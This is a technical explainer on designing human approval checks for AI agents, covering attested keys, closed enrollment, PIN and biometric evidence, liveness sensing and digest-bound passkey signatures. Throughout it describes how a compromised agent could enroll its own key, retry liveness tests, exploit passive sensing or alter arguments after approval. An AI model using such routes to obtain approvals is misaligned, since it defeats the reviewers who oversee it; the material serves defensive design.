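To enroll, the approval app has the key sign the service's challenge. The service verifies the signature and the key's certificate chain, which ends at Ledger's public root. This confirms that the key is in a genuine Ledger device and identifies the app using it. As on the other devices, it does not identify the wallet's owner, nor does it establish the app's quality. The app controls what the wallet displays and signs, so the service needs assurance that this particular app shows the full request before signing. Breckenridge and colleagues found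 no app already on sale that used the endorsement key this way, so they wrote their own.

### Why a genuine key may still be shareable

Attestation guards against an attacker who substitutes a key, and encumbrance against an approver who gives a genuine key away. Breckenridge and colleagues work through the four combinations, with these consequences:

| Key | Example | If the approver is honest | If the approver wants to delegate |
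|---|---|---|---|
| unattested, extractable | secret in a code-generating app | the agent may have enrolled or copied it | the same |
| unattested, encumbered | key in a typical push-approval app | the agent may have enrolled its own instead | the same |
| attested, extractable | bank card used with a handheld code reader | the service can rely on it | the agent can use it |
| attested, encumbered | FIDO2 credential or Ledger endorsement key | the service can rely on it | the service can still rely on it |

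The unattested but encumbered key is the most likely to mislead a buyer. The reviewer's phone may protect its key perfectly, and the vendor may truthfully advertise this, but without attestation the service has no evidence that the key it enrolled is the one in the phone.

A key can be impossible to copy and still be unencumbered, as the bank card illustrates. The bank writes the secret into the card and delivers it without involving the customer's computer, which gives the bank the assurance that attestation would otherwise provide. Nobody can export the secret. But the handheld reader holds no secret, so a customer could leave the card in a reader attached to the computer and tell the agent the PIN. Because this is possible, Breckenridge and colleagues class the key as unencumbered.

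One device can hold different kinds of keys. A Ledger owner can rebuild the wallet's cryptocurrency keys from a recovery phrase, but the endorsement key never leaves the secure element. The service therefore has to establish the properties of the specific key it is enrolling, and can't rely on the device's reputation. If software on the host could extract a key without the owner's involvement, even an honest owner couldn't prevent it, so the service should treat that key as unattested whatever its certificate contains.

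### Passkeys that sync between devices

WebAuthn uses two flags in the authenticator data to mark passkeys that sync. *Backup eligible* means the key can be copied, and *backup state* means a copy currently exists. Eligibility never changes after registration, so a service that uses the flags should treat a change as an error. A company that wants approvals to come from a single device can refuse any key with the eligibility flag set.

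That rule is only as reliable as the attestation behind it. Without one, the service cannot verify what software set the flags, and a program can report "not eligible" while keeping any number of copies. Synced passkeys commonly arrive without an attestation. Corbado, which sells passkey software, associates the "none" attestation setting with synced devices as well as with privacy. More fundamentally, an attestation describes the device that created the key, so it cannot cover a laptop that receives a copy a year later. If the agent runs on that laptop, it could gain access to the key.

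A synced passkey used for approvals therefore belongs in the first row of the table. W3C's examples use synced passkeys for consumer accounts and single-device passkeys for the workplace. Ganesan recommends device-bound passkeys for people who approve an agent's actions.

### Keeping the attacker from enrolling first

An attacker who enrolls their own key does not need to break any cryptography. Suppose the reviewer opens the enrollment page on a compromised laptop and touches a new security key. Malware discards the response and sends one from the attacker's security key instead. The attestation is valid because the attacker's device is also genuine. W3C acknowledges that the service cannot tell from an attestation whether it came from the device the user intended.

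Attestation does make the attack harder, since the attacker needs a real device of an accepted model and someone to touch it. The fraud may also be discovered, because the service has the attacker's key on file and the reviewer's device will fail the next time it signs, unless the malware intercepts that response as well. But the attacker could approve build 4f2a before the reviewer tries to use the device, and detection would then come too late.

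The remedy is *closed enrollment*, in which the service accepts a new key only from a person it has invited, through a route that the host does not control. The service can issue a one-time token, a random code that works once, for one named reviewer, and soon expires. How the token is delivered matters more than the token itself. Breckenridge and colleagues explain that Duo Mobile, an app for approving requests on a phone, authorises enrollment with an activation code shown on the host. An agent that reads the screen can therefore enroll its own key, and third-party software has enrolled in place of the genuine app. Recent Android versions of Duo Mobile appear to send an attestation, but Duo does not document checking it. A safer method is to print the token in a letter, so that the reviewer's phone can scan it and send it straight to the service.

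An employer can also send the device itself. In one of W3C's examples, a company mails an employee a security key with a passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN separately. To use the passkey, an attacker would have to steal the parcel and also read the message with the PIN, for example through malware. The company has to trust whoever prepared the device, but it already knows which key to expect.

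The most direct method is to enroll in person, which also allows *identity proofing*, or establishing which real person is enrolling. A security officer can check the reviewer against a photo ID and the staff record, then enroll the device on a computer that the agent has never controlled. The officer can check the public key on the device's screen or, if it has no screen, match the serial number in an enterprise attestation to the physical device.

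Breckenridge and colleagues mention two remote alternatives. The reviewer could enroll from a session opened before the agent took control of the host, or the device could collect biometric information and share it with the service. The session method takes little effort, but few companies can tell exactly when a computer was compromised. Sharing biometrics gives the service stronger evidence, but the service must then hold data that the reviewer can never change.

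Later enrollments need checks as strict as the first, because an attacker who can add a second device from an ordinary logged-in session doesn't need to compromise the first one. The service can require approval on the existing device for a request such as "add key 91ac for this reviewer", which stops malware from adding a key unnoticed. A delegating approver would still approve a key for the agent, so every additional key must also pass the full attestation and policy checks.

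### Replacing a lost device

Reviewers will eventually lose or break their phones. A backup of the private key would make recovery convenient, but an owner who can restore the key on another device can also give it to an agent. The key would still be attested, but it would be extractable rather than encumbered. A stored recovery phrase creates the same problem even if nobody ever uses it, because the service cannot verify that it has gone unused.

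Breckenridge and colleagues give their system no way to recover a key, so a reviewer who loses the device enrolls a new one with a new key. They suggest the service could instead store an encrypted copy of the old key, but restoring it would require a procedure much like enrollment, so the gain is small. Unlike a cryptocurrency key, an approval key doesn't control any money. Once the service retires it, the main thing worth keeping is the public half, which auditors need to check old signatures.

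To avoid an interruption, the reviewer can enroll a spare device in advance. W3C recommends that services encourage this, and WebAuthn lets the service list existing credentials so that the reviewer does not register the same device twice. The company might also name a second reviewer who can approve urgent deployments. Either arrangement is better than an emergency code, which tends to become the easiest way in. Breckenridge and colleagues found that push-approval apps often fall back on text messages, exportable code secrets or re-enrollment from a backup. These fallbacks are sensible for logins, where the main fear is locking out an honest user, but an agent that can trigger one during an approval can avoid the secure hardware entirely.

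The recovery procedure for a lost phone has to be as strict as the original enrollment, because an impostor would also tell the help desk that they had lost their phone. The service should disable the old key as soon as it receives a credible report, since this can at worst delay a deployment. It should not activate a replacement until someone has repeated the identity check.

### What attestation reveals about the owner

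An attestation certificate unique to one device would let unrelated websites recognise its owner. If the reviewer's security key presented the same certificate to an employer, a pharmacy and a dating site, the three could link the reviewer's accounts. WebAuthn avoids the simplest form of this tracking by creating a different key pair for each site, but a unique attestation certificate could make the tracking possible again.

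Batch keys are the oldest way to keep attestation from identifying individual devices. If thousands of devices share one attestation key, a site can tell which model a device is but not which unit. But if somebody extracts the shared key from a single device, revoking it also invalidates the evidence for every honest owner in the batch, while leaving it valid lets the thief enroll software as genuine hardware. A larger batch gives better privacy, but revoking its key affects more owners.

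With an intermediary, each device can have its own key without revealing it to every site. The attestation CA for TPMs sees the permanent endorsement key and issues fresh certificates that do not contain it, up to one per credential. Apple goes further with the anonymous attestation that some of its devices provide for passkeys. An Apple server creates a new certificate for each passkey and includes a value that ties it to that registration. The website can confirm that Apple certified the key, but the certificate contains nothing the site could match against another site's records. In both schemes the user has to trust the intermediary, which could link the device's credentials across websites.

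Enterprise attestation gives up this anonymity, so W3C reserves it for controlled deployments inside an organisation. If an employer already requires a named reviewer, little more privacy is lost when it also knows the serial number of a device it bought. The case for identifying a personal phone is weaker. Android has offered ID attestation, which covers a phone's hardware identifiers, since version 8.0. An employer could usually rely on ordinary key attestation and a careful check at the enrollment desk instead. Yubico's newer firmware offers a compromise on the host's side. The security key gives the computer an encrypted identifier that looks different each time, and only a computer that the owner has authorised can recognise it.

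Reviewers may worry more about their fingerprints than about serial numbers. The service never receives the fingerprints, but W3C cautions that on a phone or laptop with a built-in sensor, the browser or operating system might be able to see the biometric data, depending on the design.

The vendor may also learn when a reviewer makes a decision. Breckenridge and colleagues request a new Play Integrity verdict with every approval, so Google handles a request each time, though it need not learn what the decision was. Ledger uses its root only when it first certifies the device, and signing an approval on the wallet requires no contact with Ledger.

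## Getting evidence that a person acted

Enrollment gives the service a key that it can trace to the reviewer's device. Unless something makes the device wait for a person, though, it will sign for any program that can reach it. When a signature over "deploy build 4f2a to production" arrives, the service therefore needs evidence that the reviewer did something at that moment. How good that evidence is depends on the gesture and on which component detects it:

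| Gesture | What detects it | Can software imitate it? | What reaches the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| touch on a security key | a sensor on the key | not from the host | user presence flag |
| PIN typed on the host | the host's keyboard, after which the key checks the PIN | yes, once malware has captured the PIN | user verification flag |
| PIN typed on the trusted device | the device's own keypad or screen | only by compromising the device | user verification flag, or a signature from a key that requires the PIN |
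| fingerprint or face | a sensor and the software or hardware that compares the result | yes if an app only reports the match, no if the secure hardware requires one | user verification flag, or a signature from a key that requires the match |
| button wired to secure hardware | the secure hardware | the design aims to prevent it even if the operating system is compromised | a signature, with no separate record of the press |
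| small movements of the hand | an app that reads the phone's motion sensors | yes, by compromising the app | a signature, with no sensor data |

The service never observes the gesture itself. It receives a flag or a signature and has to trust the component that produced it.

### The two WebAuthn flags

A WebAuthn device reports user presence and user verification as two bits in one byte of the authenticator data. If no other bits are set, a touch alone gives the value 0x01, and a touch with a PIN or fingerprint gives 0x05. The device's signature covers this byte, so malware on the host cannot change 0x01 to 0x05 without invalidating the signature.

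Anyone who touches the device can set the user presence flag, whether or not they are the reviewer. W3C allows user verification by PIN, password or biometric, and the user verification flag does not record which was used. A company that wants to require a fingerprint for every production deployment therefore needs to know which methods the enrolled device accepts, as well as check the flag.

WebAuthn's default setting for user verification is "preferred", which requests verification only if the device supports it. An approval service should use "required". It should also check the user-verified flag in every response, because malware on the host could change the setting before the request reaches the device.

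If a reviewer enrolls a security key with a touch alone and never sets a PIN, a thief who finds the key can set one. The key will then report user verification, even though it verified the thief. W3C therefore forbids services from treating the user verification flag as an authentication factor until they have recorded an earlier verification with that key. It recommends that the service ask for another, equally strong factor before it starts to rely on the flag. An approval service can avoid the problem by requiring user verification at enrollment, when someone is already checking the reviewer's identity.

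### PINs and biometrics

W3C requires user verification and the use of the private key to happen inside the authenticator's security boundary. This protects the verification itself, but not necessarily the entry of the PIN. Many security keys have no keypad, so the reviewer types the PIN on the computer, which passes it to the key. NIST allows this because it requires the PIN to stay within the authenticator and the "associated user endpoint", which here is the computer.

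Malware on the host can record a PIN typed there and supply it again later. After that, the malware needs only a touch, which the reviewer may provide while trying to log in to something else. A PIN typed on the host therefore helps against a thief or a curious colleague but adds little against the agent. A PIN typed on the phone or hardware wallet that holds the key doesn't have this weakness.

NIST requires PINs to have at least four characters and recommends six. The device must stop working after no more than ten consecutive wrong attempts. A thief with ten guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit one. People rarely choose PINs at random, so NIST also recommends blocking common choices such as 123456.

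NIST limits the *false match rate* of biometrics, the proportion of attempts in which the system accepts the wrong person, to 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group. After five consecutive failures, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must disable biometrics. If each attempt were independent, a colleague who used all 50 at that error rate would have about a 0.5% chance of success. Systems that detect fake fingers or faces well enough may allow ten failures before the delay and 100 in total, which doubles that chance to about 1%.

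NIST normally requires the biometric or PIN check to be separate from unlocking the phone, although the reviewer may use the same finger or PIN for both. Without this rule, a reviewer who unlocked the phone to read a message would also unlock the approval key for any software that could call it.

### Who enforces the fingerprint

Two approval apps can show the same fingerprint prompt and give very different protection.

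In the weaker design, the app asks the operating system for a fingerprint check, receives a yes or no, and asks the secure hardware to sign if the answer is yes. The check is only a step in the app's code, and the key itself has no conditions on its use, so malware that controls the app can skip the check and request the signature directly.

In the stronger design, the app creates the key with a rule that the owner must authenticate. The secure hardware enforces this rule by signing only once it has its own evidence of a match. Malware that controls the app can still request a signature, but it won't get one until an enrolled person uses the sensor.

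The signatures from these two designs look the same, so the service must determine at enrollment which design is in use. It can do this from the key's attestation on Android or, with less certainty, from the attested app on an iPhone.

The rule should also apply to every signature, because some keys stay unlocked for a set time after a successful match. If that time is 30 seconds, a reviewer could approve build 4f2a with a fingerprint, and malware could then use the key to sign an approval for build 9c01 within those 30 seconds. The second signature would come from a genuine key, but nobody would have approved that build.

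### Authentication intent and wired buttons

NIST's *authentication intent* rule requires the person to respond explicitly to each request. Pressing a button, reinserting the device, or entering the PIN again can satisfy it.

A face scan does not always show that the reviewer meant to approve anything, because a phone's front camera can capture their face while they are reading the news. In such cases NIST also requires an explicit action, such as tapping a physical or software button.

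The choice between a software button and a physical one matters for an approval channel because malware that controls the phone's operating system may be able to operate a software button as easily as the reviewer can. Apple avoids this by physically connecting a button to the Secure Enclave. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* explains that the press reaches the Enclave without involving the operating system. Apple designed the connection so that software cannot fake a press, even with root privileges or from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

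The user confirms by double-pressing the side button on an iPhone with Face ID, or by scanning a fingerprint on a device with Touch ID. The connection exists on iPhones since the iPhone X, Macs with Apple's own processors, Apple Watches since Series 1 and several other devices. A button press does not identify the user, so a Face ID payment also requires a face scan.

Apple lists two uses, Apple Pay transactions and pairing a Touch ID keyboard with a Mac. It describes no way for another company's app to request the double press, and an App Attest attestation has no field that records one. A company building an approval app for iPhones therefore cannot assume that it can use this button. It can use a key that requires a biometric, which provides the weaker evidence described above.

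### Sensing a live hand

Liveness detection tries to distinguish a living person from a recording, a machine or a script. It is common in face recognition, where the person may have to blink or turn their head. *A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) applies it to signing. Its system signs a file only after the phone has detected the small involuntary movements of a hand.

The motion test comes from *A-Live*, a companion paper by the same three researchers (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026). Feedback between nerves and muscles keeps a hand moving slightly even when a person tries to hold it still, and a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope can detect these movements. The software records one second of readings, computes about 50 measures of their rhythm and irregularity, and passes them to a small classifier made of about 100 decision trees.

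If the reviewer used A-Tag for a deployment, the file would be the request for build 4f2a:

1. The app computes a hash of the request and passes it to its authenticator component.
2. The authenticator checks that it has received no more than ten requests in the past minute, then runs the motion test.
3. If the test succeeds, the authenticator asks the phone's secure hardware to sign the hash, together with a counter, a presence flag and an identifier for the app.
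4. Anyone with the request and the signature can check them against the registered public key, whose status appears in a public log.

The whole process, including one second of sensing, took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on the two phones that Gharib and colleagues tested. In the A-Live trials, the test wrongly rejected only 13 of 3,000 attempts by people on Android and 8 of 2,500 on iPhones and iPads.

The signature contains no motion data, so the service has to trust that the app ran the motion check. The secure hardware protects the key, but the app enforces the check, as in the weaker fingerprint design. Gharib and colleagues attribute this enforcement to the hardware in one of their proofs, but explicitly assign it to the app in their list of assumptions. They also assume that no attacker can modify or bypass the authenticator or the liveness software, and that software cannot feed false readings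 into the sensor path. An agent that had taken control of the phone would violate these assumptions, so the security proof offers little assurance when a reviewer's phone is compromised.

All three researchers work at Aerendir Mobile, the company behind the technology, and Zizi is a named inventor on a related patent. The accuracy figures come from the company's own tests.

### What the error rate means over many attempts

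*A-Tag* cites a *false acceptance rate* (the share of non-human attempts that the test accepted as human) of 0.00015 on Android, based on nine false acceptances in 61,000 attempts. On Apple devices there were none in 40,000 attempts.

An agent can try again, so the chance of at least one success matters more than the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

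P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.00015 probability of being falsely accepted, 10,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.5 false acceptances, with about a 78% chance of at least one. At A-Tag's limit of ten requests a minute, those attempts would take 16 hours and 40 minutes. An agent could therefore start on Friday evening and probably have a signature for build 4f2a well before Monday.

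The Apple result does not establish that the false acceptance rate is zero. A true rate of 0.000075 would still produce no false acceptances in 40,000 attempts about 5% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would have about a 53% chance of producing at least one false acceptance. The true rate could also be much lower.

A limit on total failures would help far more than a limit per minute. NIST allows some biometric systems at most 100 failed attempts. If the app stopped at that number, the agent's chance of success at the Android rate would fall to about 1.5%. A reviewer who fails the test less than once in 200 attempts would almost never reach that limit.

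These calculations are valid only if attempts succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful here. Gharib and colleagues ran 1,000 scripted sessions on each of 61 Android models in commercial device farms, where customers remotely operate racks of real phones. They report only the total for each platform, so all nine false acceptances could have come from one model. That model's rate would then be 0.9%, and 10,000 attempts on it would produce about 90 successes, while the other 60 models might produce almost none. Repeated attempts on one phone could also tend to succeed or fail together, because the phone lies on the same desk with the same sensor noise.

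The device farms also tested scripts that were not designed to imitate a hand. To simulate a more determined attacker, Gharib and colleagues mounted a phone on a rig with several small motors, some carrying off-centre weights, and varied their speed, position and timing. The system rejected every configuration. The paper does not give the number of trials, so it is impossible to calculate an upper limit on the success rate as with the Apple result.

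An agent might not need to imitate a hand, because the motion test is passive and the published signing procedure does not require the user to press anything. An agent that can submit a request could wait until the reviewer picks up the phone to answer a message. The test would correctly detect a live hand, and the app would sign a request the reviewer had never considered. The same weakness led NIST to require an explicit action alongside a face scan. A designer who adopts motion sensing should also require a button press.

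### Machines that press the key

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from automated traffic, ran into the problem of mechanical pressing in 2021, when it tried to replace CAPTCHAs with a security key check it called Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood. Meunier describes the process in *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs*. A visitor clicks "I am human", connects a security key and touches it, and Cloudflare checks that the attestation comes from a manufacturer it trusts. This took about five seconds, compared with an average of 32 seconds for a CAPTCHA.

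Cloudflare's system used only the registration half of WebAuthn. It gave every visitor the same username and relied on batch attestation keys so that Cloudflare would not learn who owned the security key. *Let The Right One In* (Whalen, Meunier and colleagues, 2022) reports a later public trial with 1,896 sessions, in which people took 10.6 seconds and about half of all attempts succeeded. The design in that paper discarded each public key after checking the attestation.

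Critics pointed out that the test required a touch but not necessarily a person. Product Hunt reported that Ackermann Yuriy of Webauthn Works had told VentureBeat that a drinking bird could defeat it. The toy repeatedly dips its beak, which could tap the key's sensor. Meunier had acknowledged the same possibility in the announcement. Whalen and colleagues also accept that a machine can operate touch devices, but describe biometric sensors as resistant to this attack.

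Cloudflare defended the system on grounds of cost. Meunier argued that a bird pressing the key could work no faster than the key could produce attestations, which was slower than the services that already solved CAPTCHAs for money. Responding later to a published test of the system, Cloudflare said it still made attacks more expensive than CAPTCHAs did.

That defence is reasonable for a website that wants to keep out millions of automated visits, but not for approvals. An attacker who wants build 4f2a in production needs only one press, so a machine that takes a minute to deliver it is fast enough.

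A remote agent usually has no machine that can press a security key. Someone has to put the key within reach of a motor that the agent can control. A touch requirement is therefore strong evidence against malware when the approver is honest, but much weaker against an approver who is willing to set up the motor.

### Colleagues and willing helpers

A reviewer who wants to delegate approvals to an agent can combine two of the weaknesses above by leaving a security key in the laptop, giving the agent the PIN and placing a small motor over the touch sensor. The agent can then enter the PIN, trigger the motor and obtain a signature with both the user-present and user-verified flags set. The key is genuine, its attestation is valid and nobody has extracted anything from it. The service would receive the same flags value, 0x05, for every deployment, even if the reviewer was asleep when the agent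 approved it.

A biometric makes this arrangement harder, but not impossible. A willing reviewer can make a careful cast of their own finger, whereas an attacker may have to work from a fingerprint left on a glass. NIST recommends that a biometric system accept fewer than 7% of such fakes in testing. A cast that succeeded 7% of the time would have about a 52% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts, and a good cast might do better than the average fake. NIST requires detection of fakes for face recognition but only recommends it for fingerprints.

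Motion sensing requires even less preparation from an approver who delegates to the agent. The approver can hold the phone normally and let the agent submit requests at any time, unless the app also requires a deliberate action.

A colleague who stands in for the reviewer supplies a real touch and a real hand, so neither user presence nor A-Tag can detect the substitution. Gharib et al. state that a tag does not prove identity, intent or review of the content. A PIN prevents casual use of a borrowed device only until the reviewer shares the PIN. A fingerprint is better if the reviewer's is the only one enrolled. On Android and Apple devices, an app can create a key that stops working when someone adds a fingerprint, so a reviewer cannot add a colleague's fingerprint after enrollment without disabling the key. The security officer still has to check which fingerprints were on the phone before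 enrollment.

The strongest combination requires a biometric match and a separate button press for every signature. Even this does not prove what the reviewer believed they were approving, because that depends on what the screen showed at the time.

### Proof of personhood and proof of approval

Other systems try to establish that an account or agent belongs to some real person. World ID, from the project formerly called Worldcoin, is the best known. A person visits a device called the Orb, which photographs their irises, and the system checks that those irises have not been enrolled before. The person can then prove to a website that they are one of the enrolled people without revealing which one. This is meant to stop one person from posing as thousands.

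AgentKit is a developer toolkit that extends this proof to software agents. It lets a person link their World ID to an agent, so that a website can check that the agent is linked to a unique human. A shop could then allow one free trial per person, however many agents that person runs.

Suppose the agent asking to deploy build 4f2a has such a proof. The company can conclude that some enrolled human linked an identity to this agent. It cannot conclude that this human is the required reviewer, because the proof conceals their identity. It also cannot conclude that anyone knew about the deployment, because the link may be months old. AgentKit is meant to let an agent act while its owner is doing something else, so the proof remains valid even if the owner doesn't know about the build.

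Gharib and colleagues similarly argue that proof-of-personhood systems in general do not tie their guarantees to individual cryptographic operations. In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais (2026) argues that biometric verification for AI agents has to establish presence and also link deliberate approval to specific actions. For the deployment, that means the named reviewer must make a fresh gesture in response to the specific request, on the device that the company enrolled for them. A World ID would add little, because the company already knows who its reviewers are and how many it has.

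## Tying the signature to one exact decision

If the device signs only a random number, the signature doesn't show which decision the reviewer approved, even if the device is genuine and the right reviewer has just touched it. The service has to include the decision in the bytes that the device signs, and then carry out exactly that decision, only once.

### Why a login signature is not an approval

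When the reviewer logs in with a passkey, the device signs a random challenge together with the site's details and the presence flags. In W3C's walkthrough of a login, the server checks the signature and then logs the account holder in as usual, for example by setting a cookie. Later requests rely on that cookie. Malware on the reviewer's computer can send requests with the same cookie, so a deployment request that carries it may not have come from the reviewer.

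Asking for a new login just before each deployment does not tie the signature to that deployment. The company's log might read "14:02 reviewer authenticated", followed by "14:02 build 4f2a approved", but the signature supports only the first line. If an insider changed the second line to build 9c01, the signature would remain valid, because the device never signed anything about a build. Delitz (2026) argues in *Passkey Signing* that contracts have the same weakness, since most systems record the link between the login and the document only in application logs, which the other party can dispute.

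WebAuthn can tie a signature to one decision because the device signs whatever challenge it receives. The service can therefore send a value computed from the decision instead of a purely random one. Thales does this in a transaction-signing extension, which hashes a nonce (a random value for one-time use), an algorithm identifier and the transaction details. Authenticators process the result like any other challenge, so the method works with passkeys that people already have. Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* recommends requiring a PIN or biometric for keys that will sign data.

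### Writing the decision down

The service starts with a complete description of what it will do if the reviewer agrees:

```
{"action":"deploy",
 "approver":"reviewer-12",
 "artifact":"<SHA-256 of the build file>",
 "build":"4f2a",
 "environment":"production",
 "expires":"2026-12-05T16:00:00Z",
 "migrate_database":false}
```

The description includes the "artifact" field because "4f2a" is only a label. If the signature covered the label alone, someone could attach that label to a different file after the reviewer approves, and the signature would still be valid. The database option is included for a similar reason. If the deployment system accepts that option but the description omits it, an attacker can switch it on without invalidating the signature. Kodathala and colleagues guard against such gaps by giving every tool a fixed list of permitted arguments and refusing any call that contains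 an unknown one. They also exclude the agent's own explanation from the description.

Two programs can produce different digests from the same facts if they order the fields differently or add extra spaces. The service therefore needs a *canonical* form, one agreed way to write each description. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), an internet specification, sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and standardises the format of numbers and text. JCS would also remove the line breaks above, which are only for the reader.

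Decimals cause trouble in practice because programming languages can write the same number differently. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which has its own approval protocol, writes decimals in Python's style. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample decimals would produce a different digest in a checker written in another language. The mismatch causes a rejection, so it does not let an attacker through, but it could leave an auditor unable to confirm a genuine approval. Using whole numbers, such as cents for money, avoids the problem.

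The service then computes the digest of the canonical text:

h = SHA-256(JCS(description)).

### From the digest to the signed bytes

The digest alone would make a poor challenge. If the team deployed the same build twice with the same description, both requests would have the same digest, and a signature for the first would fit the second. An attacker could also predict the challenge and collect a signature before the service had asked for one. The service therefore hashes the digest again with three other values:

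c = SHA-256(JCS({approval_id: 8813, digest: h, nonce: n, tag: "deploy-approval-v1"})).

The nonce n is fresh for each request and makes the challenge unpredictable. The approval identifier, 8813, ties the signature to one record in the service's database, so the service can mark that approval as used. The tag gives the purpose and version, so a signature made for another purpose doesn't count as an approval.

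Joining the values end to end could be ambiguous. For example, identifier 88 followed by nonce 135 gives the same string as identifier 881 followed by nonce 35. A canonical JSON object keeps the fields apart, so two different sets of values cannot produce the same text.

The service sends c to the approval page on the reviewer's phone, and the browser puts it in the client data. If the response carries no extra extension data, the phone signs 69 bytes:

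| Part | Length | Content for build 4f2a |
|---|---|---|
| site hash | 32 bytes | SHA-256 of the approval site's domain |
| flags | 1 byte | 0x05, for user presence and user verification |
| signature counter | 4 bytes | a count that some devices increase with each use |
| client data hash | 32 bytes | SHA-256 of a record containing c, the page's address and the operation type |

These bytes depend on every character of the deployment description, though they don't contain it. Changing "production" to "test" changes h, which changes c, which changes the client data hash. An auditor who has the description, the nonce and the identifier can recompute each step.

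### The service's checks

When the response arrives, the service works through these checks and stops at the first failure:

1. It finds approval 8813 and confirms that the request is still waiting for an answer and has not expired.
2. It finds the public key that enrollment linked to the required reviewer and confirms that nobody has disabled it.
3. It recomputes c from its own stored description, nonce and identifier, and compares the result with the challenge in the client data.
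4. It confirms that the operation type is the one for using an existing passkey, and that the page's address and the site hash belong to the approval service.
5. It confirms that both the user presence and user verification flags are set.
6. It verifies the signature over the 69 bytes.
7. It marks the approval as granted and stores the evidence.
8. When the deployment is due, it checks the expiry time again, changes the status from "approved" to "consumed" and executes the stored description.

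The status change in step 8 has to be *atomic*, meaning that no other request can be processed between reading the old status and writing the new one. Otherwise, if two requests arrived together, the service could read the approval as unused both times and deploy the build twice. The service also has to change the status before it starts the deployment. If it then crashes halfway, the team needs a new approval, which is inconvenient but safer than having the service restart and run the deployment twice.

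Now suppose that the reviewer has approved build 4f2a for the test environment under approval 8813, and that malware wants it in production. It opens a second request, 8814, which differs in that one field. The outcome depends on what it tries next:

| What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|
| sends the test signature as the answer to 8814 | step 3 fails, because the challenges differ |
| also replaces the challenge in the client data with the one for 8814 | step 6 fails, because the signature covers the old client data |
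| asks the service to run 8813 with "production" in place of "test" | step 8 ignores the new argument and deploys to test, or rejects the request |
| asks the service to run 8813 again after the deployment | step 8 fails, because the approval is already consumed |
| persuades the reviewer to sign 8814 by displaying it as a test deployment | every check passes |

The last row shows a failure that a digest cannot prevent. The signature correctly covers a production deployment, but the reviewer thought they were approving a test.

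### Agent Step-Up

Kodathala and colleagues built a complete version of this scheme, called Agent Step-Up (ASU). A gateway on a separate machine acts as the service and holds the credentials that tools need. The agent holds only a session token, so it must request every consequential action from the gateway.

When the agent requests a deployment, the gateway writes the canonical description, computes its digest and checks a policy that allows the action, denies it or requires approval. If the action needs approval, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only an opaque identifier, so the agent never receives the challenge or the text that the approver will read. The gateway serves the approval page directly to the approver's phone, where a passkey signs the challenge.

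The agent then returns with the identifier, and the gateway executes the description it stored earlier. The agent therefore cannot change the request between approval and action, because the gateway needs nothing else from the agent. If the agent sends its arguments again and their digest differs, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing.

When a gateway cannot perform the action itself, ASU can issue a signed, short-lived token containing the digest, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a one-time identifier. The deployment system would then have to compare the digest with the deployment it was about to run and remember which identifiers it had already accepted.

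In scripted tests, Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with an approval tied only to a run or session. They changed the arguments after approval, reused an old approval, redirected a file link, and stretched a standing permission to cover a new recipient. All four attacks succeeded every time against the session-wide approval and never against ASU. The result follows almost directly from the design, as the researchers acknowledge, but it confirms that the implementation behaves as intended.

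The gateway adds little delay. On an Apple laptop, the median time to process a request that needed approval was 3.5 milliseconds, and verifying the passkey's response took 3.4 milliseconds. Checking a stored approval offline took 0.144 milliseconds. These figures come from 300 runs of each operation and exclude network delays and the time a person spends deciding.

Kodathala and colleagues do not claim to have invented digest-based approval. They credit much the same core idea to Microsoft's protocol and to SUDP, a research design in which a custodian performs the approved operation instead of the agent. Their contribution is mainly the tests and proofs.

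### Three assumptions behind the proofs

The researchers modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol across any number of sessions. The modelled agent can choose every request, see every signature and send any message to the gateway. Tamarin checked 53 lemmas, which are precise statements about the protocol and its variants, and returned the verdict the researchers expected for each.

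Some of the 53 lemmas concern deliberately weakened designs, and the researchers expected Tamarin to refute them, so not every lemma is a proof of security. For example, removing the step that consumes an approval broke only the single-use guarantee, and replacing the passkey with a secret shared between user and gateway broke only the ability to convince an outsider. These results help show that each part of the design has a separate function.

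The main guarantee is that if the gateway executes an action, the approver agreed to that action beforehand. It depends on three assumptions, and Tamarin found an attack when the researchers dropped any one of them:

| Assumption | What happens without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| the approver decides from the card's trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation | the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the approver agrees | the signature covers the real payment |
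| only the real device holder can enroll a person's first key | the agent enrolls its own key and approves its own requests | each approval works only once |
| the page that operates the passkey shows the request that matches the challenge | the page shows one request and obtains a signature for another | an outsider can verify which request the device signed |

The right-hand column matters to anyone investigating an incident. If the approval page deceived the reviewer, the record would prove that their phone signed the production deployment, but not that they knew they were approving a production deployment. Kodathala and colleagues therefore claim non-repudiation (that the signer cannot plausibly deny a signature) only for the key.

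The model leaves out expiry times and the free text that some standing permissions allow. It also assumes that the gateway host and the phone are secure.

### What current agent runtimes do

A developer who adds an approval step to an agent usually relies on a *runtime*, a software framework that runs the agent and can pause it for a person's decision. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, testing nine and reviewing the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the ten, smolagents, has no built-in approval step.

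Of the eight mechanisms the researchers could measure, three kept an approval tied to its action, one did so in part, and four failed. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for instance, ties each call to one canonical set of arguments and won't resume if they have changed. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments the saved session contains when it resumes. With either, the reviewer could approve build 4f2a, and someone with access to the saved session could then change it to 9c01, which the runtime would deploy.

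Such flaws can persist after a published warning. An earlier report listed versions of Agno up to 3.0.9 as vulnerable to this substitution, and Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.1.3, the newest release they tested.

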